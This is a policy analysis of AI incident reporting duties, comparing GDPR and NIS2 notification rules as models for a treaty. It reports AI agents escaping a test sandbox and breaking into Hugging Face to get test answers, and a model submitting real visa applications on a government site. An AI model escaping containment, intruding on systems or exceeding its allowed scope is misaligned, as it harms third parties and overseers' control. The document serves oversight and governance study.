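# Harmonizing firms' duties to notify national authorities of serious AI incidents

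## What a duty to notify consists of

A duty to notify is a legal obligation on a firm to tell a public authority about a defined kind of event within a set time. Such duties are common in safety law. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied established reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, pesticides and dams. Legislators have created similar duties for firms that lose personal data or suffer serious cyberattacks, and more recently the European Union and several US states have done so for AI developers. The state laws focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

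These laws differ on which events count, how fast a firm must report and what the report must contain. The differences would matter a good deal if governments agreed to a treaty under which states warn each other of dangerous AI incidents, because states would have to base their warnings on the reports that firms file with national authorities.

### Why a treaty needs reporting duties in national law

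Treaties bind states, but firms hold the facts about an AI incident. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revealed that the intruders were its own agents, running on two of its models, one of them unreleased. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents had escaped a sealed test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, then broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder, but only OpenAI knew which models were involved, what the test was for and which safety filters the researchers had switched off.

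Arnold and Llerena treat this difference in knowledge between companies and governments as the main reason for mandatory reporting, and they expect the difference to grow. Developers are often the first to use their own strongest models, and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

A treaty on AI incidents needs two reporting steps. First, a firm reports to its national authority under national law. The authority then passes all or part of the report to other states or to an international body under the treaty. This second step, called onward notification, can go through a national contact point, the one office in a state that sends and receives such messages.

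The treaty cannot make up for gaps in the firm's duty to notify. An event too small to fall under the domestic law never reaches an official who could forward it, and information that the domestic form does not require will probably be missing from the international notice too. The delays at each step also add up. A bill before the US Congress would create a similar chain within one country. According to the news site PYMNTS, a firm would have seven days from discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify the Department of Commerce, which would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. If the 48 hours start when the firm's report arrives, Congress could learn of a grave incident nine days after the firm did.

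In some countries courts can apply a treaty directly, without a new statute. Even there, a reporting deadline is of little use until domestic law designates an office to receive the reports and sets a penalty for failing to report. The European Union relied on its own law when it ratified the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, in May 2026. It declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies through the existing EU AI Act.

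### The seven elements

A duty to notify has to specify seven things: who reports, which events they report, when the firm counts as aware of an event, how long it then has to report, what the report contains, who receives it, and what the recipient may do with it. A data theft illustrates all seven. Suppose an intruder copies an online shoe shop's customer list, with names, addresses and past orders, on a Monday night. At noon on Wednesday a technician notices an odd transfer in the logs. At noon on Friday a security contractor confirms the theft.

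The shop is the obvious party to report, but it may rent its server from a hosting company, which may spot the theft first. A law can put the duty on either or both. AI incidents raise the same problem but involve more parties: the developer of a model, the business that builds a product on it, and whoever suffers the damage. Wei and Heim favour wide coverage when knowledge is scattered like this, and they cite evidence from aviation. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that other sources had already submitted.

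A trigger is the legal description of an event that makes a report compulsory. For the shop, it might be "theft of customer data". The drafter still has to decide whether a stolen file counts if the shop had encrypted it, and whether a break-in counts if the intruder's software crashed before copying anything. Such a break-in would be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event that did cause harm is a harm event, and Wei and Heim use "incident" for both. They don't use it for a hazard, which is a condition rather than an event, such as a server with a weak password that nobody has yet exploited.

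Those are working definitions. Wei and Heim noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025. Their own definition excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, such as the theft of a model, though negotiators would probably want a frontier AI treaty to include them.

A case from 2026 fits the idea of a near miss well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure.

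Whether an event is a near miss can also depend on what harm a law covers. The Hugging Face breach harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, so it was a harm event. Under a trigger that starts at a billion dollars of damage, it looks like a near miss at most. A treaty that used the terms "harm event" and "near miss" without specifying the kind and amount of harm would let parties classify the same event differently.

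Arnold and Llerena also point out that some triggers depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows a higher risk of catastrophe. A firm could then decline to report because it does not yet know these facts, even though the report was meant to help people find them out.

Awareness is the level of knowledge that starts the firm's deadline. The shoe shop might count as aware on Wednesday, when the technician saw something odd, or on Friday, when the contractor was sure. Under US securities rules, a public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, counted from when it determines that the incident is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Such a rule gives a firm some reason to assess the incident slowly, unless the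 law also limits the time for assessment. With AI, a firm may become aware long after the event even if it doesn't delay. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, five months after the earliest of them. A deadline counted from the event could have expired before anyone at the firm looked at the logs.

If the law gives the shop three days, the notice is due at noon on Saturday if the clock starts on Wednesday, or at noon on Monday if it starts on Friday. A short deadline gets a warning out while others can still protect themselves. It also takes people away from containing the damage, and what they write in the first hours is partly guesswork. The usual compromise is staged reporting, with a short first notice followed by fuller updates and a final report as facts emerge. Arnold and Llerena accept that a small number of very severe events need a rapid response. They think many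 others, including the Hugging Face breach, could run on a more relaxed timetable, with only a simple notice at the start where speed would hinder the repair.

In its report the shop would put the number of customers affected, the kinds of data taken, the way the intruder got in and what it has done since. An AI report needs different facts. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still wanted to know about the OpenAI agents:

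- how hard the test environment was to escape
- what instructions and incentives the agents had
- how their safeguards differed from those of the public models
- how long the firm took to notice, and how much effort it then needed to stop the agents
- whether it had seen similar incidents before

The state laws that Arnold and Llerena examined require little more than a date and a brief summary, so a report filed on time under them could still omit every item on that list.

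The shop's report could go to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency or the police. The choice matters because the recipient must be able to understand the report and act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that information that stays inside a state agency with limited authority costs nearly as much as information that somebody uses. The US federal government was still choosing its recipient in the autumn of 2026. In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that the task force did not put anyone in charge of designing the disclosure process until days later, when it chose Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War.

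Finally, the recipient needs powers, and limits on them. The authority notified by the shoe shop might offer advice, order the shop to warn its customers, fine it, publish the case, or send the file to a neighbouring country where some of the customers live. These powers affect what firms are willing to write down. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems seldom both help an industry learn from its mistakes and punish the people who made them, because the prospect of a fine makes people less candid.

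A treaty cannot work unless national authorities are allowed to send incident reports abroad. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows but does not require European regulators to share information with countries that have a confidentiality agreement with the European Commission and the member states. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes this provision as an option for sharing information with American regulators.

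### Authorities, victims and the public

Telling an authority, telling the victims, and telling the public or investors are separate acts. The shoe shop may have to do all three. Its customers need a quick, plain warning so they can watch for fraud. The authority needs technical details that would help the next intruder if the shop published them. Shareholders want to know how much the theft will cost.

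All 50 US states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, but only in some cases must the company also notify a regulator, according to Merken and Scarcella. Their examples all involve a familiar kind of loss. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour while testing a model may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if no data leaked and the behaviour harmed no investors or consumers.

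Voluntary disclosure fills some of that gap. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government, and OpenAI published a summary of the Hugging Face breach. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies then decide how, when and what to report, and that those that report openly draw more scrutiny than those that don't. A government that relies on public announcements will also learn of an incident no sooner than everyone else, which makes it hard to warn another state in time.

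### Gaps and duplication

A chain of reports can have a gap, either because no law covers the event or because nobody passes a report on. If an intruder gets into the shoe shop but copies nothing, and the law covers only theft, the shop files no report. If the intruder does copy the customer list, the shop may tell its own country's authority, but the authority across the border, where half the customers live, may never hear of it.

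A duty to notify can cover an incident in one jurisdiction but not in another. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified authorities in the EU. GovAI also notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI firms, companies that rogue agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. It takes this as a sign of important gaps in reporting. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because authorities may have received confidential reports that the public cannot see.

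Duplication is the opposite fault, where a firm has to make several incompatible filings about one event. A shoe shop with customers in all 50 US states faces 50 data breach laws whose requirements differ. If one document satisfied them all, the extra work would be trivial. But when the laws define the event differently or start their deadlines at different moments, the firm has to write separate accounts of the same breach while it is still trying to stop it. Internationally, if two countries forward differently worded reports of one breach, the recipient may also count it twice.

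Wider triggers and more recipients close gaps, but they also multiply filings unless someone coordinates those filings.

### No treaty in force requires notification of AI incidents

The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the Council of Europe (2026) calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It is not in force. When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe explained that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. By late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database showed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not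 a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If all four had arrived in early December, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

Older treaties on nuclear accidents and disease could cover an incident involving AI, but the radiation or the outbreak would trigger the duty to notify. For AI itself, there are proposals, such as the UN AI advisory group's call for a global incident reporting system, and one bilateral promise. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are summit announcements and not a treaty. They match closely, except that the American text uses "super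 intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

They also leave most of the seven elements unspecified. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either government should be able to quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's worry that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, the AI result Bessent announced was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions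 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reported the agreement, had no news of the channel.

The channel also lacks a dependable supply of reports from the American side. Merken and Scarcella surveyed US law in September and found no reporting system that generally required companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 Chinese rule that does require generative AI providers to report "illegal content" to the government, but that is very different from reporting that an agent has broken out of a test.

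## Personal data breaches under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's main law on personal data. It has required firms to notify authorities of data breaches since May 2018. It is older than the EU AI Act and the American state laws on frontier AI, so it provides much more evidence on how a duty to notify works in practice.

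### What firms have to report

A personal data breach triggers the GDPR's duty to notify. It is a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or that lets somebody see or obtain the data without authorisation. The cause can be an accident or a crime. A ransomware attack that locks a hospital out of its patient files is a breach even if the attackers copy nothing.

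The main duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 33, it must notify the national data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A firm that does not notify therefore needs a good reason, for example that a stolen laptop was strongly encrypted and the firm has a copy of the files. The firm must notify within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, "where feasible", and must explain any longer delay.

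Many controllers use a processor, a company that handles personal data on their behalf. The shoe shop's hosting company is a processor, and an AI company whose model answers customers' questions on the shop's website usually is too. A processor must tell the controller about every breach without undue delay, however small the risk. Article 33 does not give processors a deadline in hours or require them to notify the authority.

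The controller's notification must contain at least four things:

- the nature of the breach, with the kinds and rough numbers of people and records affected, where possible
- a contact who can answer questions
- the likely consequences
- what the controller has done or plans to do about it

A firm that lacks some of this information can send it later, in phases. None of the four items expressly covers the cause of the breach.

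The controller must also keep a register of all its personal data breaches, including those too minor to report. The authority can use the register to check whether the controller judged the risks properly.

Article 34 requires the controller to tell victims directly, in plain language, if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The controller need not do so if encryption makes the data useless to whoever obtained it, or if it has since removed the high risk. Where contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement is enough. The controller therefore records every breach in its register, notifies the authority of those that may well put people at risk, and tells victims only of the high-risk ones.

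### When a firm becomes aware

The GDPR does not define awareness, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, has issued guidance. Its *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022) treat a controller as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate for a short time, during which the notification period does not run.

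One of the EDPB's examples is a lost USB stick with unencrypted personal data on it. The firm may never find out whether anyone read the files, but it knows it no longer has them. It is therefore aware of a breach as soon as it realises the stick is missing.

Under the EDPB's approach, the shoe shop's 72 hours would probably start on Friday, when the contractor confirmed the theft, if the shop had investigated promptly. If the technician had ignored the logs for two days, the authority could argue that the shop should have known sooner.

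In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for notifying a breach late and documenting it poorly. CookieLawInfo (2021) describes this as the first cross-border GDPR fine on an American technology firm. Staff at Twitter's American parent, which processed the data for its Irish company, had recognised a potential breach by 3 January 2019. The Irish company learned of it on 7 January and notified the regulator the next day, but the Commission held that it should have known by 3 January. A controller therefore cannot excuse a late report by pointing to slow communication within its corporate group. An AI developer that does its research in California and deals with European regulators through a Dublin office could face the same problem.

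### One authority or many

A breach often affects people in several countries. A firm with its main European establishment in one member state notifies only the authority there, known as the lead authority, which then works with the authorities in the other affected countries. If the shoe shop is in Lyon and has customers in ten member states, it notifies only the French authority.

A firm with no establishment in the EU has to notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. Such firms usually have to appoint a representative in the EU, and earlier guidelines recommended notifying only the authority in the representative's country, but the EDPB changed this in October 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, having a representative does not give a firm access to the lead-authority system. Under the GDPR, that system requires a real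 place of business in the EU, and a representative is only a point of contact. An AI developer in Toronto with users in all 27 member states could have to notify authorities in each of them within 72 hours.

In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. Italy's data protection authority later faulted the company for not notifying it of the breach.

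### How the duty has worked

Firms notify authorities of many personal data breaches. According to CookieLawInfo, the law firm Linklaters found that notifications rose by an average of 66% over the GDPR's first year. The law firm DLA Piper, which collects figures from European authorities each January, counted an average of 363 notifications a day in the year to January 2025. The following year, the average was 443 a day, or roughly 160,000 over the year.

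The national totals differ by more than population can explain. In the year to January 2025, the Dutch authority received about 33,000 notifications and the German authorities about 28,000, although Germany has more than four times as many people. Firms in the two countries probably apply the same threshold differently, since Dutch firms are unlikely to lose data five times as often per inhabitant. Dutch firms also started reporting earlier, because a national law had required them to report breaches since 2016.

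Many of the reports concern small mistakes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received about 7,800 in 2024, and roughly half involved letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Some of those will have mattered, for instance if a medical letter went to a neighbour. But figures like these support the objection that the GDPR makes firms over-report.

The incentives also favor reporting when a firm is in doubt. A firm that fails to notify risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide to the two articles. The EDPB guidelines confirm that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Reporting does take some staff time, both at the firm and at the authority.

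Firms also have a reason not to report a breach. Helbing points out that poor security is a separate infringement, which the authority can punish alongside a missing notification. A firm that notifies may be giving the authority its first evidence of poor security. So a country's authority can receive thousands of trivial reports and still not learn of serious breaches, and the totals cannot show how common either problem is.

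Fines for breaking the notification rules have been modest for companies as large as Booking.com and Meta. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. When Ireland's regulator fined Meta €251 million in December 2024 over a Facebook breach from 2018, only €11 million of that was for an incomplete notification and poor records, and most of the rest was for how Facebook had designed the system.

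Regulators have largely accepted the over-reporting objection. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported a higher threshold and a longer deadline in a joint opinion published on 10 February 2026. *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB's announcement of the opinion, predicts that these changes would mean much less administrative work for organisations "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data".

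That prediction depends on firms recognising high risks. If a firm wrongly rates a breach as moderate, the authority will find out only by inspecting the firm's register or hearing from a victim or journalist. Authorities would also see fewer of the moderate breaches that can reveal a pattern, such as the same faulty software at fifty companies.

### The proposed reform

The European Commission proposed changing these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. McDermott's *EU proposes major GDPR and Data Act reforms* reports that firms would have 96 hours to notify the authority, and would have to do so only for breaches likely to result in a high risk, the threshold that already applies to telling victims. Firms would still have to record every breach.

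The higher threshold matters more than the extra day. Tim Hickman of the law firm White & Case (2026) welcomes the 96 hours but expects them to make very little difference to most companies, because a first report is bound to be general, and the details follow later. The shoe shop would have until noon on Tuesday instead of noon on Monday. Under the new threshold, it might not have to report at all if the thief took only names and old orders.

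The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, changed their position on the deadline. A compromise text of 21 May, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the high-risk threshold but returned the deadline to 72 hours. It would also have the EDPB publish one list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to create a high risk and another of circumstances in which it is not. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that it sets a deadline of 96 hours. The Council also rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU reporting portal in favor of one portal in each country, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

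None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which the privacy campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* (2026). In mid-November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. For now, firms have to meet the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold.

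The EDPB (2026) adopted a common template for breach notifications in June and took comments until 5 August. The template is meant to run as an online tool with ready-made options, which should help small firms that have no lawyer or data protection officer.

The form is much more detailed than Article 33 requires. It covers, for example, the type of attack, the kinds of data, the security measures in place at the time, and the countries affected (DLA Piper, 2026). Firms can attach documents such as a ransom note. They can also mark a notification as incomplete, and will often need to, since few will have all these details within three days. National authorities do not have to adopt the template, though DLA Piper expects most of them to.

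This template comes late. The GDPR gave every member state the same trigger, deadline and four minimum contents for breach notifications, yet eight years later firms were still filling in different national forms. If the parties to an AI treaty want reports they can easily compare and forward, they will probably have to agree on the form itself at the start.

### Which AI incidents the GDPR covers

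An AI incident falls under Article 33 only if a breach of security affects personal data. The ChatGPT leak of 2023 qualifies, although a leak of conversation titles alone might not qualify under the proposed threshold. Article 33 would also cover an attack that tricks a company's AI assistant into revealing customer files, or a break-in to a clinic's database by an AI agent, since it applies whether the intruder is a person or a program.

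In the clinic's case, however, the clinic would have to report because it controls the data. The agent's developer would have to report only if data under its own control were also affected. Similarly, if the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had reached users' personal data, the platform could have told the authority what data the agents saw and how many people were affected, but not the facts that only OpenAI knew. An authority can therefore learn from a GDPR report that an AI incident has happened without learning most of what an AI regulator would want to know.

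Theft of a model is harder to classify, because a model consists of numbers rather than customer records but can memorise parts of its training data. The Council of the EU acknowledges in its May text that personal data, including sensitive kinds, may remain in an AI model. If a thief could extract people's names and medical details from a stolen model, the theft could well be a personal data breach. Otherwise, the developer could have nothing to report under the GDPR, however dangerous the model is.

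Many of the incidents that worry governments most don't involve personal data, such as an agent escaping from a test environment, a model deceiving its developers, or a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen. An AI system could shut down a power station and cause deaths without triggering Article 33. The article also doesn't apply when a developer trains a model on personal data without a legal basis, because that involves no breach of security, though it can violate other parts of the GDPR.

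The GDPR covers near misses only in part. A firm whose customer list has leaked must report the risk of fraud before any fraud takes place. But this duty arises only if the firm has lost, altered or exposed personal data. If an agent gets into a company's network and the security team stops it just before it reaches the customer database, the GDPR does not require the company to report the event or even record it in its register.

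## Cybersecurity incidents under NIS2

If an AI agent breaks into a power company's network without reaching any personal data, the company probably still has to report it under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, because the intruder could have cut off the electricity. NIS2 also sets out when national authorities have to pass a firm's report to other states.

NIS2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), binds the member states, which had until 17 October 2024 to write its rules into their own laws. A firm's duty to notify therefore comes from a national law based on Article 23.

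### Who has to report

NIS2 lists 18 sectors in two annexes. The first contains the more critical ones, such as energy, transport, banking, health, water and digital infrastructure. The second includes food, chemicals, some manufacturing, online marketplaces and research. NIS2 generally applies to firms in these sectors that operate in the EU and are at least medium-sized (roughly 50 employees or more). It also applies to some firms of any size, including telecoms operators and the only provider of an essential service in a country.

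The directive divides these firms into "essential" and "important" entities. Both have the same duty to notify, but authorities supervise essential entities more closely and can fine them more. The maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever figure is higher.

The shoe shop is not on the list, because a shop that sells only its own stock is not an online marketplace. Its hosting company is probably on the list, because it provides cloud computing or data centre services.

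Neither annex mentions AI developers. A developer falls under NIS2 only if it also does something the annexes list, most likely cloud computing. The directive defines cloud computing as a digital service that gives customers on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A company that lets customers run its models over the internet, on capacity that grows with their use, arguably fits this definition, but one that only trains models or publishes them for download does not. A developer that runs AI agents on its customers' own systems might instead count as a managed service provider, a firm that operates other organisations' IT.

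A lab whose main goal is commercial research could also qualify as a research organisation, but this is of little use for foreign labs, since research organisations answer to the state where they are established. A cloud provider based outside the EU, by contrast, must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services, and that state then has jurisdiction. If the Toronto developer counts as a cloud provider, it would deal with only one country's authorities under NIS2, whereas it might have to notify those of 27 countries of a personal data breach.

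Article 26 of NIS2 places cloud providers under the jurisdiction of the member state where they have their main EU establishment. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) writes that NIS2 has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority, and gives the example of a cloud provider that has to report in each country. This fairly describes the position of a hospital group with clinics in several member states, but the cloud example is hard to reconcile with Article 26.

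One odd effect of NIS2's list of sectors is that a large company can count as an electricity firm because it has a few solar panels on its roof. An AI developer could therefore come under the directive because of its solar panels, even if its models would not bring it in. *A patch for the NIS2 Directive* (2026), by Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, welcomes a "bug-fix" that would stop companies from being covered in this way.

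### What makes an incident significant

Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that run on a network. Firms must report significant incidents, which are those that have caused or could cause severe disruption to the firm's services or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people.

NIS2 requires firms to report an actual compromise that could have caused serious damage, even if it did not. Once the agent is inside the power company's network, the company has an incident, which it must report if the agent could have caused a serious power cut. If the firewall had kept the agent out, the event would be a near miss, which the directive defines separately. Article 30 lets firms report near misses voluntarily. Firms that NIS2 does not cover, including AI developers, can also voluntarily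 report near misses and significant incidents, and doing so creates no new obligations for them.

The definition suits the victim of an attack better than its source. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital has an incident, but the developer has one only if the agent also compromises the developer's own data or services.

Words like "severe" and "considerable" leave much to judgement. For cloud providers and other digital firms that work across borders, the Commission replaced them with numbers in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024). Unlike the directive, this regulation applies directly in every member state. An incident at one of these firms is significant if it has caused or could cause any of the following:

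- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the firm's annual turnover, whichever is lower
- the theft of the firm's trade secrets
- a death, or considerable damage to someone's health

Successful and apparently malicious access to the firm's systems is also significant if it could severely disrupt operations. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an attacker who hides in a network to cause disruption later. Smaller incidents count as one significant incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent cause and together exceed the financial threshold.

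For any firm with a turnover above €10 million, the financial threshold for reporting an incident is €500,000. Overtime, forensic investigators, legal advice and lost revenue count towards it, but fines do not. A fairly ordinary incident at a large AI company could exceed this threshold, whereas some reporting triggers written for frontier AI require at least a billion dollars of damage.

The trade secret criterion matters even more for AI because the theft of a model may not be a personal data breach. An unreleased model is normally a trade secret if its developer has taken reasonable steps to protect it, so a developer that counts as a cloud provider would have to report the theft under NIS2.

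The regulation adds separate thresholds for each kind of provider. The Commission raised several of them after consulting on a draft, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In the table, "many users" means more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

| Provider | Complete outage | Reduced service | Compromised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, content delivery networks and managed services | More than 30 minutes | More than an hour, for many users | Any suspected malicious act, or any other cause that affects many users |
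| Data centres | Any length | More than an hour | Any suspected malicious act |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks | Any length, for many users | Any length, for many users | Any suspected malicious act, or any other cause that affects many users |

Data centres must also report when someone compromises physical access to the building.

Suppose the shoe shop's hosting company is a medium-sized cloud provider with 20,000 users in the EU, so "many users" means more than 1,000. The company must report if its whole service fails for 40 minutes. It does not have to report a three-hour slowdown that affects 800 users, unless the losses exceed the financial threshold. It also does not have to report a configuration error that exposes the data of 300 users. But it must report if a thief copies the customer list of a single shoe shop, because suspected malicious acts have no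 minimum number of users.

The 1 million figure matters only for services with more than 20 million users in the EU. An AI service with 40 million would reach it at 2.5% of its users.

### From early warning to final report

The deadlines run from when the firm becomes aware of a significant incident. For digital providers, the European Commission uses the same test of awareness as the EDPB, a "reasonable degree of certainty" after a first assessment. A firm must promptly assess suspicious events, including those it hears about from a customer or a journalist.

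If the hosting company confirms the theft at noon on Friday, it must send the national authorities an early warning by noon on Saturday. In this warning, it only has to state whether it suspects a crime or other malicious act, and whether the incident could affect other countries. According to the directive's preamble, the warning should contain just enough to alert the authorities and let the company ask for help, so that reporting does not take staff away from dealing with the incident.

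The authorities must reply to the firm, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the firm asks, advice on limiting the damage. This gives firms a practical reason to report early, beyond the deadline itself.

The firm must submit the fuller incident notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, in this case by noon on Monday. The notification updates the early warning and gives a first assessment of the incident's severity and impact, along with any available indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers, that other firms can look for on their own networks. After that, the authorities can ask for status updates.

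A final report is due one month after the firm submits the notification. It must describe the incident in detail and give the likely root cause or type of threat, the measures the firm has taken and any cross-border impact. If the incident is still going on at that point, the firm files a progress report instead, then files the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

Article 23 requires firms to report an incident's root cause, which is useful and which the GDPR does not require. But it does not require details of any AI model involved, and the victim of an attack would seldom have them.

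Firms may hesitate to file even the short early warning. In *Four clocks, one incident*, a 2026 analysis for a privacy professionals' association, Chatzitheodorou warns that a firm's first filing may become the official record against which regulators judge its later statements. Article 23 provides some reassurance, because the mere act of notifying cannot increase a firm's liability. Failing to notify counts as a serious infringement.

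### How a report reaches other states

The firm sends its reports to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), whose specialists help organisations handle attacks. In some states, firms report instead to a supervisory authority, which must immediately forward the notification to the CSIRT. The CSIRT or the authority then informs the national contact point, which NIS2 calls the single point of contact.

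National authorities must inform other affected member states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of a significant incident without undue delay "where appropriate", in particular if it concerns two or more member states. They pass on the type of information that the firm reported, while protecting the information's confidentiality and the firm's commercial interests. The CSIRT or supervisory authority can also ask the single point of contact to forward the firm's notification itself to its counterparts in those states.

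Every three months, each single point of contact also sends ENISA a summary with anonymised, aggregated data on incidents, threats and near misses, including those that firms reported voluntarily. ENISA shares its findings with the member states every six months.

Much of NIS2's reporting system would suit an AI treaty. The states that can act on an incident get the details, and the central body can look for trends without needing the name of every firm. Asking about cross-border impact in the early warning is a particularly good idea, because officials then learn on the first day that another country may need to be told.

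The weakest point is the authority's deadline. A firm has 24 hours to notify the authority, but the authority only has to forward the information without "undue delay", and it decides when forwarding is appropriate. This gives a government some room to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. A government can also withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential national security interests, an exception that states would probably invoke often for frontier AI.

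The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives officials less choice than NIS2 does about whether to share incident reports. Since 11 September 2026, it has required makers of digital products to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that one online platform sends each report to the manufacturer's national CSIRT, to the CSIRTs of other states where the product is available, and to ENISA. The manufacturer's CSIRT can delay forwarding a report only in exceptional circumstances. An AI treaty could also make forwarding the default.

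It would also need a better test than which states are "affected". That test works for an outage, because the hosting company knows where its customers are. But if a thief copies a dangerous AI model from a server in Dublin, nobody knows where the thief will use it, so every state is potentially affected.

NIS2 does not oblige member states to notify countries outside the EU, but it allows CSIRTs to exchange information with their counterparts there. Article 17 also allows the EU to conclude agreements that let those countries take part in the network of national CSIRTs. A treaty could use both provisions. But sharing reports does not guarantee a joint response. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, by the cyberattack research group EuRepoC, found that coordination was lacking. It also found that states had not made a single joint attribution (an official statement naming the attacker) for an incident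 targeting the EU.

### How national laws differ

NIS2 sets a minimum, and Article 5 lets member states go further. They can extend it to local government and universities, or exempt some firms that work in defence or law enforcement. They also have more discretion over what counts as "severe" disruption at a hospital or a power company, since the Commission's numerical thresholds cover only digital providers. States can still set stricter rules for those providers too.

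So far, states have differed most obviously in timing. Many missed the October 2024 deadline, and some still had no law in early 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, nearly 14 months late. As of February 2026, Austria's was due to take effect later that year. Firms in Germany report through the portal of the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, according to *NIS2 Incident Report Templates* (2026), a guide by the compliance software company Orbiq.

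The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) counts 635 incident notifications in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. It attributes the rise partly to NIS2 and a parallel law for the financial sector, and partly to better detection and more attacks. So for at least a year, a company in Brussels and a similar one in Vienna had different duties under the same directive.

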